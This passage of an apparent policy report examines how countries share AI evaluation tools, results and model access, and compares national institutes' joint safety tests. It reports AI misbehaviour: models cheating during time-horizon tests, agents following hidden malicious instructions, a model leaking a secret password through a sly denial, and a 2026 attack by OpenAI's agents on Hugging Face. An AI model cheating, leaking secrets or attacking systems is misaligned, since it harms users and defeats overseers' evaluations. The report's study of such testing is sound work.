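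Having no standard also has drawbacks. CEPA warns that companies could face a patchwork of overlapping national regimes. The timing objection is much weaker against a standard for reporting tests than against one that prescribes the tests, because evaluators could change their methods and still report the same details, such as the token limit, the prompts and the number of attempts.

Openly shared tools are a public good, so they invite free-riding. A country gains nothing extra by helping to pay for a tool that is free, so each can wait for someone else to pay. Open sharing may therefore leave everyone with fewer tools than they need. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists this incentive among the failures of cooperation on AI safety. The loss comes from middle-sized institutes that could have built something but decide to wait. A country that would never have built a cyber range does no harm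 by downloading one.

Members could pay dues, or contribute test questions in their own languages, in return for votes and access to private items. But a compulsory contribution shuts out the poorest countries, and pooled projects can go badly. Bucknall and colleagues note that ITER, a fusion project financed jointly by several rival powers, is nine years behind schedule, while private companies are on track to overtake it. They also cite the International Space Station as a working product of American and Russian cooperation. Free-riding is more dangerous when countries share results. A government that relies on others' findings can dismiss its own testers, and after a few years it may have nobody able to notice a bad finding.

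The last objection is that sharing creates dependence. The country that maintains a tool decides what it measures and which faults to fix first. Once other institutes have built their work around the tool, they will find it hard to leave, so wide adoption gives the maintainer power over them. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, observes that a public body can own its facility and still depend on a supplier for software, updates and security. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* raises a similar concern about whole economies, where reliance on American or Chinese AI could narrow a state's choices while its formal sovereignty looks intact.

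An open licence addresses part of this, since anyone can keep a copy of the software and change it. Joint governance addresses another part by giving users a vote on what the maintainers do. Tran's test is whether a workable alternative remains technically, contractually and organisationally. Most institutes would fail the organisational part, because a vote and a copy of the code don't provide engineers to maintain it. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* treats dependence on American and Chinese technology as unavoidable. If so, the important question is how long a country could manage after losing its supplier. It could keep using software it had already downloaded, but a developer can withdraw access to a model in a day.

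### Tiered sharing

Several of the replies above amount to sharing some things widely and others narrowly. Put together, they suggest a scheme with tiers.

| Tier | Material | Who may hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Harness software, reporting forms, containment advice, worn-out test questions | Anyone |
| Members | Questions in current use, cyber ranges, marking guides, test logs | Institutes that accept rules on confidentiality |
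| Restricted | Weapons questions, undisclosed software flaws | Cleared staff in one country or a few allied ones |

Material can move into the open tier as it ages. Once every strong model completes a cyber range, publishing the range has little downside and gives beginners something realistic to practise on.

An institute could share a finding without sharing the test questions behind it, for example by warning other governments that a model helps with making a biological weapon. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up UK AISI, told CEPA that he could imagine such warnings reaching China. But the recipients would have to take the warning on trust, and the CEPA article says that governments don't want to rely on companies' claims or on classified American assessments. If the warning is public, attackers also learn which model to use.

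The other weak point is deciding who belongs in each tier. Bradley attributes Britain's close partnership with the United States to their membership in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance. If tiers followed alliances like this one, a skilled institute outside the alliance would be limited to the open material indefinitely. Promoting institutes that pass a published test of competence would be fairer, but states are unlikely to give up their discretion over who sees their secrets.

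### Tools, results and access compared

The arguments look quite different when applied to each kind of sharing.

| Argument | Shared tools | Shared results | Shared access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | For | For | Little bearing |
| Independent repetition | Against a single toolkit | Against relying on one tester | For |
| Local languages and harms | For, if adaptable | Against relying on distant testers | Weakly for |
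| A say in thresholds | For joint standards | For, if recipients help set the threshold | Weakly for |
| Hazardous material | Against | Weakly against | Against, if safeguards are off |
| Leaks into training data | Against publishing items | Little bearing | Little bearing |
| Common blind spots | Against a single toolkit | Against | Little bearing |
| Early standards | Against fixed methods | Against | Little bearing |
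| Free-riding | Weakly against | Against | Little bearing |
| Dependence | Weakly against | Against | Against relying on consent |

Some arguments for one of the three kinds of sharing weaken the case for another. If independent repetition is valuable, a country loses that value when it accepts another's result without running its own test, so the case for mutual recognition has to rest on saving money and on trust in the tester. Repetition is the main argument for shared access, but it justifies having a few competent testers rather than giving every government a turn, and more testers with an unfiltered model would mean more places from which it could be misused.

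The case for sharing is strongest for tools, provided that hazardous items stay private and someone maintains a second toolkit. None of the arguments gives a developer much reason to open its model to more governments.

### What can countries without a frontier developer do?

Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks that these countries can't control frontier development and should stop trying. He says foreign technology rules worked when officials could settle them quietly before politicians took much interest, as with the EU's data-protection law. AI is now too prominent for that. The American administration watches who regulates its companies, and a developer can enlist its help to escape an EU requirement that becomes a real burden. Leicht calls the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice "a very effective implementation tool" but doubts that serious enforcement will follow.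 He expects even less from treaties, because the United Nations can't act against the wishes of a major power.

He argues that these "middle powers" should defend themselves against misuse, protect their economies and govern how AI is deployed at home. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) likewise says that middle powers can compete in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. On this view, a national institute would do better to test the systems that its country's hospitals and banks use than to try to influence a release in California.

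Much depends on whether one jurisdiction's rules change the model that everyone gets. Schwab and colleagues report both sides. Christoph (2026) argues that a developer can mostly satisfy the EU with extra documents and sell the same model everywhere. Iradukunda (2025) replies that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that making a different model for each market would cost too much. If Iradukunda is right, EU enforcement could protect people elsewhere even if no other country received any tools, results or access. The main threat to that protection would then be a collapse of enforcement under pressure, which Leicht forecasts but which has not happened.

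Schwab and colleagues find that middle powers have largely made the change Leicht recommends. Most of their rules concern the use of AI in areas such as public administration, platforms and finance. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions have provisions on evaluation or verification, but only six of those provisions are in binding law. Almost every evaluation body lacks the power to act on what it finds. This is a problem for advocates of shared tools, because better software would produce more findings without giving these bodies more authority. Governments could fix part of this problem through domestic policy. A ministry that can't stop a release can still refuse to buy the product, and to make that decision it needs competent testers and access to the product.

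In an interview with Reed, Leicht has since proposed a much more ambitious plan, in which allied democracies would build their own frontier models at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. By comparison, the British government initially committed £100 million over two years to its institute, according to Chatham House. Leicht argued that countries without such models get all the risks of AI and few of the benefits, according to the transcript published by 80,000 Hours. His plan would give the allies full access to their own models, but still none to unreleased American or Chinese ones.

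Okolo and Raji instead ask who has the right to make the rules. They complain that most of the world is invited only to the sidelines of meetings or given a finished agreement to sign. By July 2025, no Global Majority country had signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, although five Latin American countries had helped negotiate it. They want Global Majority countries involved from the start in developing standards, including ones that suit places with poor internet connections. They also call for rotating leadership, dedicated funding, and regional centres of expertise in cities such as Nairobi, São Paulo and Jakarta.

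Okolo and Raji's view that these countries have ambitions of their own has some support. Schwab and colleagues found that Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted the only bills outside the EU that would impose all three of evaluation, risk assessment and incident reporting on AI providers, though none has become law. But Okolo and Raji write about AI governance in general, and their proposals go further on standards than on access. A centre in Nairobi would still need a developer's consent to see its next model. This doesn't refute their argument, because one can accept Leicht's forecast about American power and still think it unjust that most of the world has no say.

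Wilkinson and colleagues share much of Leicht's pessimism about the present. In their view, the United States has no incentive to bind its own industry, and China can't accept outside access to confidential weights and training processes. They expect rapid progress only when a crisis makes inaction too damaging, as when countries agreed on international nuclear safety norms after Chernobyl and adopted new banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis.

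Their evidence helps identify the conditions under which a crisis leads to international coordination, but it is weaker support for expecting a crisis to do so. Of the three cases Chatham House examines in detail, only the financial crisis produced extensive international rules. The WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 led to reforms in Britain but little international governance, and the response to COVID-19 was mostly improvised. The paper concludes that coordination is most likely when harm hits all the major powers equally, the cause is clear and suitable institutions already exist. The 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a library of AI models and data, hardly meets the first condition, since its direct target was one company.

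If preparation matters this much, countries have a reason to train testers and agree on methods before they can agree on anything binding. Chatham House proposes giving safety institutes formal duties in a crisis and having the Network host cross-border response teams. It suggests building on groups whose members already trust one another, such as the Five Eyes, the EU, the G7 and the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN. Most African and Latin American countries belong to none of these. Yet in the paper's own account of 2008, countries left out of the negotiations had the new rules imposed on them, which is what Okolo and Raji fear.

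The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025), written largely by Chinese institutions, would put the United Nations at the centre instead. That would solve the problem of membership, but it would also bring in the consensus procedure that, according to Chatham House, tends to weaken agreements. A team of close allies could examine a dangerous model sooner, but it would then have to persuade governments that had no part in the test.

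## Surveys and interviews: how unevenly the capability is spread

Both sides in the argument over sharing the capability assume that most countries cannot test advanced AI well. Researchers have checked parts of this assumption by counting laws, public bodies and computer chips, and by interviewing people who assess AI systems in poorer countries. None of these studies gave several institutes the same model and graded their work, so they provide only indirect evidence about testing skill.

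### Laws and public bodies in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues' survey, published in August 2026, covers 19 countries and the EU. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators for rules on general-purpose AI. They divided each document into provisions, usually one per section, and recorded who had to do what and whether the duty was legally binding. When a completed search found nothing on a subject, they recorded the absence as a finding. Outside experts then checked the results for each jurisdiction. The survey counts France and Canada as having no frontier developer because the estimated training compute of Mistral's and Cohere's models falls below its threshold.

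The team found 101 relevant documents containing 382 provisions. Only 85 of the provisions (22%) are in binding law, and half of the jurisdictions have none of their own. The EU has 26 and Brazil has 18, together more than half of the binding provisions. Not all of these binding provisions apply to developers. Brazil's come from criminal, judicial and electoral rules. The United Kingdom has 12, all in its statutes on online safety and on crime and policing, and none imposes a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model.

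The six binding provisions on evaluation or verification mentioned earlier are from a total of 136. Four of the six require an evaluation, and two of those four, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's 2025 framework act, apply to the model's developer. Schwab and colleagues contradict their own count when they write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. Either way, at most two of the legal systems in the sample require a developer to evaluate its model, and the EU's duty doesn't require an outside evaluator.

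Of the 136 provisions, 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 for assessment by an independent third party; some cover both. When governments ask for independent checks, they tend to borrow the idea from older kinds of regulation. For example, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells financial institutions to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year.

The provisions list 16 kinds of check but seldom define what counts as a pass, and a country could copy them all without learning how to run the tests. Human uplift testing, which measures how much a model adds to what people can already do, appears only in the EU's code of practice and UK AISI's account of its own approach. Tests of whether people can stop or override a system appear in four provisions, three of them from New South Wales.

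Schwab and colleagues also listed 144 public bodies that help govern AI. Close to four in five existed before they took on AI work, and only nine are dedicated AI regulators. Nearly half of the 144 can enforce rules, but only four of the 31 bodies created specifically for AI can do so, and one of those is only proposed, in a Kenyan bill. Most of the enforcement power therefore lies with ministries and regulators set up for other purposes. Eleven jurisdictions have an evaluation body, but only the EU's has the power to act on its findings.

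Government guidance can have more influence than its legal form suggests, which a survey of legal texts would miss without interviews. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Japan's 2026 procurement guideline calls for tests before release and again after a major model update, although only companies selling to the government have to comply. In Chile, the consumer agency recommended that businesses be open about their use of AI. Another expert said that industry resisted at first, but that chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI.

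The counts are also less exact than they look. A government that writes long guidelines with many sections is credited with more provisions. The framework draws heavily on the EU's AI Act, so the EU was bound to score well. Language models helped to extract 471 of the 587 records (the 382 provisions plus 205 absences), though a researcher checked each against the original. The summary table shows evaluation provisions for Taiwan, but the text shows none. These problems probably don't threaten the main finding, because a few errors would not turn six binding provisions out of 136 into a large share. The bigger limitation is that Schwab and colleagues recorded each body's legal mandate but did not measure whether it has the staff, money or technical ability to carry it out.

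### Budgets and powers of the institutes

*Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief by Dias that the non-profit Partnership on AI published in February 2026, gives some budget figures. The table combines them with the legal powers that Schwab and colleagues recorded. Their survey did not cover the American institute, so its entry relies on the CFG comparison described earlier.

| Body | Funding, in US dollars | Power over developers |
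|---|---|---|
| United States (CAISI) | $82 million | Relies on agreement |
| United Kingdom (UK AISI) | $65 million | No statutory mandate; tests models that companies choose to submit |
| EU AI Office | $51 million | Can demand information, evaluate models, require changes, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines |
| Canada | $36.5 million | No enforcement powers |
| India | About $2 million for trust and safety | No enforcement powers |
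| Japan | No figure | No enforcement powers |
| Singapore | No figure | No enforcement powers |
| South Korea | No figure | No enforcement powers |
| Australia | No figure | No enforcement powers |

The funding column is not a reliable ranking. Dias dates the four largest figures to 2025, but the endnotes cite an American budget submission for the 2025 fiscal year and the CSIS paper of October 2024. The figures are therefore older than they seem, and the American one may be a request to Congress rather than money the institute received. They also appear to cover different periods. The British figure roughly equals £50 million, one year's share of the government's initial two-year commitment. The Canadian figure roughly equals C$50 million, which Canada's 2024 budget spread over five years. If the figure is that five-year total, Canada's institute had closer to $7 million a year. The EU AI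 Office has a whole law to enforce, so only part of its money can go to testing.

India's $2 million is still very little. The highest estimate given earlier for testing one model on UK AISI's security tasks was about $266,000, so $2 million would pay for testing seven models and leave almost nothing for staff. Brazil's initial allocation for trust and safety is roughly $7 million. Wages are lower in both countries than in Britain, but commercial models and rented chips generally cost about the same.

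A bigger budget doesn't guarantee better tests, as the expensive biology trial with beginners showed. Legal power doesn't guarantee them either. The EU AI Office has the strongest powers in the table, but Schwab and colleagues cite Iradukunda's view that it has too few resources for its mandate. The Office has hired METR, a private evaluator, to help it assess the risk of losing control of a model.

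Neither Dias nor Schwab and colleagues counted the institutes' staff, though that figure might be the best indicator of skill. Even with headcounts, institutes would be hard to compare. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, looked at the AI workforce in several countries but did not rank it, because their sources define AI jobs differently. An institute with 50 staff might have 40 people who can run an evaluation, or only five.

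### Where the computing power is

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study by the research group Epoch AI, covers 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. The United States had about 75% of their combined performance and China had 15%, leaving about 10% for the rest of the world. Germany, Japan and France used to be leaders in high-performance computing, but Epoch AI describes their role in AI clusters as marginal. Dias cites Epoch AI for the claim that 75% of the world's clusters are in the United States, but the figure measures performance, and a country could have many small clusters with little computing performance.

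The dataset behind these percentages, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, covers only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. If some countries or companies disclose less than others, the true shares could be quite different. A machine's location also doesn't determine who uses it, since companies rent out capacity over the internet.

Governments and universities own a shrinking share of total computing power. According to Epoch AI, industry's share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's fell below 20%. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* page gives annual growth of 2.7 times for private computing power and 1.8 times for public. At those rates, the ratio of private to public increases by half every year. In May 2025 the largest known public machine, El Capitan at an American national laboratory, had less than a quarter of the performance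 of Colossus, which belongs to the AI developer xAI. Colossus had 200,000 AI chips, and its hardware was worth about $7 billion.

An evaluator needs far less than this. Dias gives the example of HELM, a large benchmark from Stanford University that scored 30 models on accuracy, bias, toxicity and four other measures. Running the open models took an estimated 19,500 hours on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. A single GPU would need more than two years to do this. Japan's ABCI 3.0, which opened to users in January 2025, has 6,128 GPUs, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. It could supply that many GPU-hours in a little over three hours.

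A country with one such machine therefore has plenty of hardware for running benchmarks of this kind on open-weight models. Evaluators still have to get time on it, and as Prabhakar and colleagues note, a list of supercomputers doesn't show which ones outside researchers may use. HELM's researchers paid $38,001 to access closed models through the developers' commercial interfaces. They didn't need a supercomputer of their own, but they could test only what the developers were selling.

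America's share of the world's chips is therefore a better indicator of who can build frontier models than of who can test them. It still affects testing indirectly, because the companies that own the chips also decide who gets access to unreleased models.

### What practitioners say they lack

Dias studied AI assurance, which means assessing whether a system is trustworthy and communicating the finding. This is broader than frontier testing because it includes audits and certificates for ordinary products. Dias interviewed 20 practitioners working in East and Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa, and combined their accounts with published research and advice from a working group.

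Many interviewees called the lack of computing power a major obstacle. Renting GPUs from Google costs between about $500 and $64,000 a month, depending on their performance, and most academics and civil-society groups can't afford the high end. Evaluators also need a reliable internet connection, which only 38% of Africans had in 2024. Japan's public machine is little help to evaluators in countries that have nothing similar.

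Skilled evaluators may be harder to obtain than chips. A government could buy GPUs within a year, but training evaluators and persuading them to stay takes much longer. A technical evaluation requires skills in machine learning, programming and statistics. To judge effects on people, evaluators may also need a lawyer, a sociologist or somebody who knows the hospital or bank that uses the system. Dias reports that many people in poorer countries cannot afford training, that there are few courses, and that skilled professionals often leave for better pay. One interviewee said that certification bodies in many developing countries lack the money and staff to add AI to their work.

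Demand is weak too. Another interviewee said that the companies paying for assurance in these regions are mainly those with international clients, and that they do it because of rules such as the EU's AI Act. So European law may be creating some testing work elsewhere. But a firm that tests a product for European buyers will test what those buyers ask about, which may not include the harms that worry people at home.

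Local law can make testing more expensive. AICE Africa, a research organisation in Kenya, wanted to assess AI safety without breaking the region's data-protection laws, so it used blockchain cryptography and federated learning, in which a model learns from data that stays on separate devices. Dias says that anonymising the data could have protected people's privacy equally well for a fraction of the cost. The brief thanks two people from AICE, so this is probably the organisation's own account, and regulators might disagree that anonymising the data would protect privacy equally well.

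The most political obstacle is fear of retaliation. The EU's requirements for foreign AI companies have brought threats of tariffs, and Dias thinks developing countries might face a similar response if they passed similar laws. Most of them have less economic power than the EU, and some depend on foreign aid. This is plausible but rests mostly on inference, because ministers and officials would have to fear a tariff, and the brief lists the interviewees' backgrounds as civil society, assurance firms and academia.

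Another possible explanation for inaction is domestic opposition, which may be enough to stop a law even without foreign pressure. Chile's AI bill, which would require evaluations, has been before the legislature since 2024. Schwab and colleagues consulted two Chilean experts, one of whom said that universities, businesses and civil society had all opposed the bill at public hearings. Both said that the government that took office in March 2026 had not supported it. Neither expert mentioned foreign pressure.

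Twenty interviews can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. Dias did not choose the interviewees at random, and mostly writes "many" or "one interviewee" instead of giving numbers. People who work in assurance also have a reason to say that it needs more funding. Their complaints about cost are easier to believe because evaluators in rich countries make them too. The fear of retaliation has less support from other sources.

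### Adapting one test for India

An Indian project shows how much work can remain after somebody shares a test. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, or BBQ, is an English-language test from 2021. It asks a model questions about short descriptions of situations, which often don't contain enough information to answer. For example, a model might read that two people of different races were in a shop when a phone disappeared, and then be asked who took it. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that keeps choosing people of one race is relying on a stereotype.

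BBQ covers age, disability, gender, nationality, physical appearance, race and ethnicity, religion, socioeconomic status and sexual orientation, but not caste, a major basis of discrimination in India. A model could get a perfect score and still treat a surname associated with a low caste as a sign of dishonesty. Translating the questions into Hindi wouldn't reveal this, because none of them is about caste.

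Dias describes how researchers made BharatBBQ, a version for India:

1. They went through the question templates by hand, removing some, changing others and adding new ones.
2. Human annotators checked whether the templates were relevant to Indian life.
3. The researchers translated the templates into seven Indian languages.
4. Human translators checked the automated translations. In Hindi, for instance, many verbs agree with the gender of the subject, so a careless translation could give away an answer that the English leaves open.
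5. The researchers developed new metrics for scoring the answers.

Only then could they run the models and have another language model judge the answers.

BharatBBQ got a good design and a stock of starting questions from BBQ, but it still needed people who understood Indian society and translators for every language. India has 22 official languages and more than 120 altogether. Covering just the official ones would take about three times as many translations as BharatBBQ did. Other researchers have written new Indian bias tests instead of adapting BBQ.

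The earlier cost comparison assumed that adapting a test suite costs a tenth as much as building one. That is probably too low for a test of social bias. It may be more accurate for a cyber range, since computer networks work much the same way in Mumbai as in London. Free test material therefore saves the most money on tests that need little local knowledge, which weakens the argument that shared tools will help countries test for local harms.

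### Where benchmarks come from

Even before chatbots became popular, machine-learning researchers relied on datasets from a few institutions. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) traced the datasets that researchers used to train and compare models. Just twelve institutions had introduced the datasets behind more than half of the uses counted. The study predates today's general-purpose models and covers research datasets rather than safety tests, but it counted what people used, which is better evidence than a list of what exists.

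Dias argues that the pattern persists in AI assurance. Practitioners work mostly in English, which fewer than 20% of the world's people speak, and many tests reflect the concerns of rich countries. A Western benchmark for toxic speech may miss the coded words that people elsewhere use for an ethnic group. Tests of software that detects AI-generated media have not accounted for the poor-quality recordings that are common in some countries. These examples show how a test can fail in countries it wasn't designed for, but not how often this happens, and Dias gives no count of benchmarks by country or language. Institutes have also run joint tests that examined differences between languages.

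Some newer test material comes from a wider range of countries. Aya, a project organised by the AI company Cohere's research lab, brought together researchers from 119 countries and produced an evaluation suite that supports 101 languages. This is a good sign for shared tools, because people in many countries helped make the material instead of only downloading it. However, the organiser is part of an AI developer based in Canada, and 101 languages is few compared with the estimated 1,500 to 3,000 in Africa alone. A suite can also support a language without covering the harms that matter to its speakers. For example, a question about race translated into Hindi would still miss the harms that matter to Hindi speakers.

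The countries that write benchmarks often also help decide what requirements AI systems should meet. Dias cites a 2024 survey by a United Nations advisory body, which looked at seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries took part in all of them, while 118, mostly in the Global South, took part in none. Dias counts Kenya as the only developing country in the Network, although India and China have AI safety institutes or similar bodies of their own.

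## Joint tests: whether different institutes get the same result

The Network's joint testing exercises compare institutes more directly than the surveys do, because the members worked on the same models and published what they found. But usually one institute ran the models while the others translated the questions and graded the answers. The exercises are therefore good evidence about translation and grading, but weaker evidence about whether two institutes working separately would get the same result.

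*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records each member's role in the three exercises that the Network had published by October 2026.

| Exercise | Models tested | Test material | Who led | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Three benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | The three leads |
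| Languages, February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Up to 699 harmful or tricky prompts in each of ten languages | Singapore and Japan | Singapore, with extra runs by Japan and Australia |
| Agents: fraud and leaks, July 2025 | Two unnamed models | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | Singapore | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea |
| Agents: cybersecurity, July 2025 | Two unnamed open models | 119 hacking tasks | United Kingdom | United Kingdom, EU AI Office, Australia |

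### The pilot and the language exercise

The pilot is now mainly of historical interest. According to Adan and colleagues, the American institute ran the pilot's multilingual tests, and the model did substantially better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba. The pilot's report names only the three leads, so the other members' contributions are unknown.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, which tested whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. (The United Kingdom led a separate strand on cybersecurity.) The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. The institutes translated the prompts from English into nine languages, though some languages got only part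 of the set. Singapore used Moonshot to run the prompts on both models. A third model graded each reply on whether it was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, and whether it was a refusal. People who spoke the language then graded the same replies, and their verdict counted when they disagreed with the third model.

Human graders judged one model's replies acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. The report does not identify which model got which score. Scores in most other languages were slightly lower than in English, and all were within roughly 10 to 15 points of the English scores. Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

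Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Chinese prompts themselves, with the same settings but slightly different computing environments. This was the closest the exercise came to a replication, but the two institutes' chapters do not compare their scores with Singapore's. A rough comparison is possible for Japanese jailbreaks. The main report gives an acceptability rate of about 50% for at least one model. In Japan's run, the attacks succeeded 63.7% of the time against one model and 33% against the other, so the models resisted about 36% and 67% of them. Neither figure is close to 50%, but Japan's run used automatic grading and the main report used human grades, so the gap may have nothing to do with who ran the models.

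### The agent exercise

The third exercise was the largest. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account and names Singapore and the United Kingdom as the leads. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources also lists Japan as a lead, but Adan and colleagues found no record of Japan leading either strand.

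In the strand on fraud and leaks, agents worked with simulated tools, such as a mock email account, so that nothing they did had real effects. In some tasks, the agent was told to do something harmful and passed by refusing. In others, the request was innocent but a file or web page contained a hidden malicious instruction, and the agent passed if the attack failed and it didn't refuse the request. The rest were innocent but vague or risky tasks, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

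The larger agent, a closed model, passed 46% of the tasks on average across the nine languages, and the smaller, open-weight agent passed 23%. People and two other models graded the agents' work. One automatic grader disagreed with the people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The highest disagreement rate in the language exercise had been 18.9%, for Japanese. The models and tasks were different, so this is only weak evidence that agents are harder to grade than chatbots.

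These scores come from a single run. With 156 tasks, a pass rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about eight points either way. The larger agent passed 57.1% of tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi, but some of that gap could be chance. Seah and colleagues therefore give more weight to patterns of behaviour than to exact figures.

In the cybersecurity strand, three institutes ran two models, called E and F, on 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 tasks from InterCode. They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt and the same tools. Each institute then changed different settings. Dividing the work made it efficient to study the settings, but the institutes did not check one another's results.

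### Where the results came apart

Differences began with translation. In one Malay prompt, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to copy it, which sounds much more innocent. A prompt about getting around the copyright on T. S. Eliot's work no longer tested misuse for the Canadian graders, because his copyright expired in Canada in 2016. Models also often replied in the wrong language. One answered Telugu prompts in English more than 75% of the time, so its Telugu score was partly a score for English text.

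Translating the agents' tools was harder, because the tools are computer code and programmers in many countries write code partly in English. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool that used it, the tool could fail, which can make an agent look safer than it is. In Farsi, both agents did better than in English on tasks with an innocent user, including those with hidden malicious instructions. Canada's institute, which graded the Farsi results, suspected that the agents were less able to follow hidden instructions in Farsi, rather than better at noticing them. It expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in the language.

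Model settings caused differences that a simple protocol would miss. In the cybersecurity strand, raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, reduced Model E's success rate but hardly affected Model F's. Model F could choose only among the 64 most likely next tokens, while Model E had no such limit, and Seah and colleagues suggest that this explains the difference. The same temperature therefore did not make the two models equally random. The chapter's closing summary mistakenly attributes the decline to Model F, so an institute that relied on it would adjust the wrong model.

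Several other choices mattered less than the testers expected. Rewording the agents' instructions or removing one of their tools had no significant effect on success. Agents that lost a tool often worked around the loss, for example by running Python from the command line. Doubling the token limit to 5 million hardly helped either. Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it was mostly repeating itself. As described earlier, the AI Security Institute later found large gains from much higher limits with stronger models. If a protocol had fixed the limit at 2.5 million based on the joint exercise, testers would soon have underestimated the best models. Seah and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

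Automatic graders caused some of the largest differences. Japan's institute published full counts for 400 replies from each model in the language exercise. People judged 81 of the first model's replies unacceptable, and the automatic grader flagged 41 of them. For the second model, it flagged 11 of the 30 replies that people judged unacceptable. It never flagged a reply that people had accepted.

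| Share of Japanese replies judged acceptable | Human graders | Automatic grader |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 79.8% | 89.8% |
| Second model | 92.5% | 97.3% |

The grader and the people disagreed about the acceptability of only 10% of the first model's replies, but the grader missed about half of what it was meant to catch and made the two models look more alike than they were.

Many of the replies that the automatic graders wrongly passed opened with a warning and then gave harmful advice. In a French example, a model had to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It replied that it couldn't reveal the password but could confirm that it wasn't "Delta012", and the grader counted the secret as kept. In tests of agents, the graders sometimes passed an agent that had begun a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, whereas people counted that as partly complying.

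Human graders also disagreed. South Korea's institute reported significant disagreements among four reviewers, and some reviewers changed their minds when they saw a reply again. Vij and colleagues describe a case in which the French and English replies had much the same content, but only the French grader thought the reply was detailed enough to act on. Such cases were a minority, as more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages arose because the model had given a different answer. Two chapters of the agent report also give different English pass rates for the larger agent, 60% in the French chapter and 57.1% in the Canadian one, possibly because one institute left out tasks that nobody could grade.

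Testers found some faults only by reading the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. One InterCode task told the agent to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file was really "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, the agent needed a file from the internet that it couldn't reach from the test machine, although a tester could open it in an ordinary browser. A keyword search found signs of faults like these in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The faults did not cause all of those failures, and a stronger model might have worked around them. But an institute that looked only at the scores would have attributed all of the failures to the models.

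### What written instructions fixed

The testers wrote or revised instructions as they went along. The table covers both the language and the agent exercises.

| Source of difference | Instruction or change | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Run settings | A common baseline for attempts, tokens, temperature and tools | Other sampling settings differed between models |
| Calculating scores | One calculator for all the languages | Graders still had to enter the right labels |
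| Replies that nobody could judge | A "not applicable" label | Some graders used it readily and others forced a pass or fail |
| Human graders swayed by the automatic grader | Automatic verdicts kept off the main grading sheet | People still disagreed about borderline cases |
| An unclear prompt for the automatic grader | Definitions of passing as well as failing | Disagreement with people stayed between 15% and 41% |
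| Translated tools | Follow the coding habits of each language | Mismatched names still broke some tools |

The instructions worked best when there was something definite to copy, such as a number or a formula. They helped less with questions of meaning, such as whether sending a doctor someone's medical details without removing the name counts as a leak. The evidence for the improvements is mostly the testers' own account, because they did not measure agreement before and after each change.

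Several of the instructions exist only because of earlier mistakes. The original prompt for the agents' automatic graders described only ways to fail, and the graders sometimes flagged successful runs as failures. A newcomer who receives the corrected prompt avoids that mistake. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that, after a meeting in San Diego, the Network's members agreed that evaluators should check their results, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are short. They did not agree on how flexible a reporting template should be. The Network then published its best-practice guidance in 2026.

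### How far one tester's choices can move a score

Two results from 2026 show much larger differences, and in each case a single organisation produced all the scores. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (September 2026) published two scores on the same day for the same model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, and 99.9% on a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task.

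Both scores can be correct. The first is better for comparing models from different developers, and the second is closer to the best this model can do. An institute with only the standard harness would have underestimated the model by 37 points. The better harness depended on features designed by the model's developer, so this case also supports the earlier argument that testers get better results when they are closer to developers.

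In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. Two institutes could therefore get the same transcripts from the same harness and still publish figures that far apart. A one-sentence rule for scoring cheating would make them agree, but someone would first have to notice the cheating, which takes skill and access to the transcripts.

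### Protocols and skill

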